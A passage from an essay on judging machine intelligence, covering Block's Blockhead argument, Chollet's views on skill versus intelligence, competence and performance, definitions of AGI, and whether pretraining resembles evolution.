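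Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating the lookup machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, as a null hypothesis, meaning the explanation to assume until evidence refutes it. Similarly, psychologists who study animals don't credit an animal with sophisticated thought if a simple reflex would explain its behavior. Millière and Buckner judged that even the models of early 2024 were more than Blockheads, because they could blend patterns from their training into new outputs. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the case much stronger. But refuting Blockhead rules out only the crudest explanation, and the shortcuts researchers have found in real systems are all less crude.

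### What skill shows in a person

Chollet reaches a conclusion like Block's with a different argument. He argues that we can safely assume people who play chess well are intelligent, because no one is born knowing chess. They must have learned it using a general ability that they could also have used to learn many other things. A chess program may have got its skill without such an ability.

Some invented numbers illustrate this point about evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a stranger is good at learning new things, and that 20% of good learners play strong chess, compared with 1% of everyone else. Learning that the stranger plays strong chess raises the chance to 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. Now suppose the stranger is a machine, and that engineers can make a machine play strong chess equally easily whether it is a good learner or a poor one. Learning that it plays strong chess then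 leaves the chance at 50%.

Even among people, chess skill is a poor way to rank intelligence. A 2016 meta-analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Chollet's inference still holds because it is about whether a player has the general human capacity to learn, which poor chess players also have.

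He then claims that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire a broad range of new skills. That is too strict if "demonstrates" means "is good evidence for". A skill is better evidence of intelligence the harder it is to get by other means. Skill at chess turned out to be easy to get by other means. Shieber's numbers rule out producing sensible conversation on any topic by pure lookup, so such conversation is better evidence than chess, even though it is also a single task.

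### Moving goalposts

The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". Chollet also quotes Reed's remark that a person who beat the world chess champion would be considered very bright, but a machine that does it is no longer considered intelligent once people know how it works.

Chollet answers that people who make this complaint confuse intelligence with its product, in this case the chess program that researchers wrote. He thinks the critics were right not to call the program intelligent, and that the mistake was picking chess as a test of intelligence.

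That is a good defence of changing the test once, but it gets weaker each time it is used, because a critic can always say that the latest success came about in the wrong way. Chollet's test will soon be in its fourth version. The organisers gave specific reasons for each change, and they didn't explain away GPT-6 Astra's result. But outsiders usually can't check whether a model has practised on similar games, so a critic who makes this objection should state in advance which result would count as success.

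### Performance and competence

A score can also make a system look worse than it is. Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. In an example from Noam Chomsky that Block discusses, people's knowledge of their language would let them understand sentences of any length, but limited memory, boredom and death prevent them from doing so.

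In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines. When the two behave differently, one may lack an ability, or may just face a superficial obstacle to showing it. Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers put similar constraints on both sides or adapt the task to each. For example, GPT-6 Astra got the higher of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores when it could keep its reasoning between moves, as the human players could.

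The philosopher Cameron Buckner warned in 2021 that researchers tend to compare machines with an inflated picture of human thought. They tend to excuse a person's mistake as a lapse of attention but treat the same mistake by a machine as proof that it lacks the ability. One example of the inflated picture is the description of ARC-AGI-2 as fully solvable by humans, even though the average tester fell far short of solving every task.

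Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two such biases in 2024. One is to assume that a machine's failure always reveals a missing ability, when the cause may be incidental to the task. The other is to assume that a machine which succeeds by an unhuman method doesn't really have the ability. The small network that learned modular addition is a useful example for the second, because its method is general even though no schoolchild adds by rotation. Block would agree that an unhuman method doesn't count against the network. He imagined Martians who behave just as people do but process information very differently, and thought denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism."

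People can also abuse the distinction in the machine's favour. If a supporter can blame every failure on some obstacle, no test can show that an ability is missing. A claim of hidden competence should therefore name the obstacle, and removing it should raise the score, as it did for Astra. The obvious excuse for KataGo's losses to the ring attack is that the program had too little time to search, but it still lost most games when it searched for far longer. Those losses look much more like a gap in what it has learned about Go.

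### Judging a system by what it achieves

Many people would say that how a machine succeeds doesn't matter, only what it gets done. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Neither definition depends on how the machine does these things.

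There are good reasons to judge a system by its results. Employers, patients and governments mostly care about results, which everyone can observe, whereas the internal process is often secret or poorly understood. Chen adds that if researchers defined intelligence as learning efficiency, they might neglect the highly accurate models that society needs now.

A definition by achievement also requires more generalisation than it seems to. Most jobs change and involve unexpected events, so a system that did most of the world's work for several years without help would have handled many situations its developers had not foreseen. The word "autonomous" in OpenAI's definition is therefore important. A company could in principle automate a thousand occupations one at a time, by collecting data on each and retraining its system whenever a job changed. But people would then be doing the adapting,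 and Chollet would say that the intelligence was largely theirs.

Whether AGI has arrived can depend on how it is defined. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the definitions he compared, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on skill acquisition or on a profile of human mental abilities did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, and his sources date from 2024 and 2025, so some of these results may be out of date. But he is still right that the definitions measure different quantities and that better data about a system won't make them agree.

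### Is pretraining like evolution?

People, too, are born with assumptions about objects and space, practise for years and rely on many rules of thumb. If a language model's training counts against it, evolution should presumably count against people. On this view, pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, is more fairly compared with evolution than with one person's education. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made roughly this argument in 2025 when he called pretraining a crappy kind of evolution.

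Chollet had already replied in 2019 that evolution passes on very little information. It can record only features of the world that affect survival and stay the same for a very long time. Core Knowledge is therefore ancient and mostly shared with other primates, and it contains nothing about chess, law or programming.

The size of the genome partly supports him. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, and each holds at most two bits, so the whole genome holds at most about 6 billion bits. That is about a fifth of what the smallest Llama 3 model could store by the estimate above, and only part of the genome is involved in the brain.

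But a small amount of information can help a lot. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe most of their behaviour to their genes and much less to clever learning. Since the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections individually, it must contain compact rules for wiring them up. These rules let a newborn animal learn very quickly, as when a foal walks within hours of birth. Zador accepts that evolution can pass on only limited information through the genome, but his argument undermines the inference that this information can't help much.

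In 2020, Uri Hasson and colleagues went further, arguing that brains, like artificial networks, work by closely fitting a dense sample of the situations they meet, and that evolution does part of the fitting. If so, human generalisation would be less special than Chollet believes. Their account explains face recognition better than it explains algebra or piano-playing, which our distant ancestors never practised. Chollet compares the mind to the human body, which evolved for life on the savanna but can also swim across lakes and climb Mount Everest.

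Chollet's wish to exempt inborn learning strategies when he counts priors also raises a problem of consistency. A model can acquire such strategies during training, as DeepMind's AdA did. If people get credit for strategies that evolution gave them, it is hard to see why AdA should get none for those it acquired in training.

Researchers also disagree about how to compare the amount of experience children and models learn from. By age 13, a child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, and Llama 3 trained on more than 100,000 times as many. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has pointed out that children also see. He estimated that about 10¹⁴ bytes pass through the optic nerves in the first four years, at least as much raw data as a large model's training text. However, blind children learn to speak and reason well without visual data, so raw bytes can't be the right measure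 of experience.

The comparison with evolution therefore holds for only some of what a model gets from pretraining. Broad assumptions and ways of learning can fairly be compared to what people inherit, but memorised exam questions, chess openings and ARC's colour code are more like schooling or, at worst, a copy of the answer key. Examiners would hold them against a human candidate too.

### When the route changes a decision

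For many purposes, it doesn't matter how a system succeeds. Chollet himself calls task performance a perfectly appropriate measure when the only goal is to handle the task as specified. A chess program that can only play chess is fine for someone who wants a chess opponent. The method also doesn't matter when someone can check every answer. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as correct if Claude had found it by luck.

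How a system succeeds matters when it will face cases that nobody has tested. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12, which can't supply the answer to 13 × 12. Someone who knows that a system is using such a table can predict exactly where it will fail, even though it scores perfectly on the questions the table covers.

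How a system succeeds matters more when conditions change often. Suppose two systems are each right in 95% of cases like those in the test. In changed conditions, one has a general solution and stays at 95%, while the other relies on a shortcut and drops to 50%. If 10% of real cases involve changed conditions, then in every 1,000 cases the first system makes 50 errors and the second makes 95. If conditions never change, the two systems are equally accurate, and a buyer should choose the cheaper one.

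An opponent can make that share much larger. KataGo's weakness caused it almost no losses until someone set out to produce the ring position in every game. Fraud detectors and spam filters have the same problem, because the people they are meant to stop will look for whatever they get wrong and exploit it repeatedly.

A model's test score also misleads people who read it as they would a person's. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also interview a client and notice that a document is missing. The exam doesn't test these abilities directly, but people who learn enough law to pass usually pick them up. A model may pass without them, so an employer who wants them has to test for each one under conditions like those of the job.
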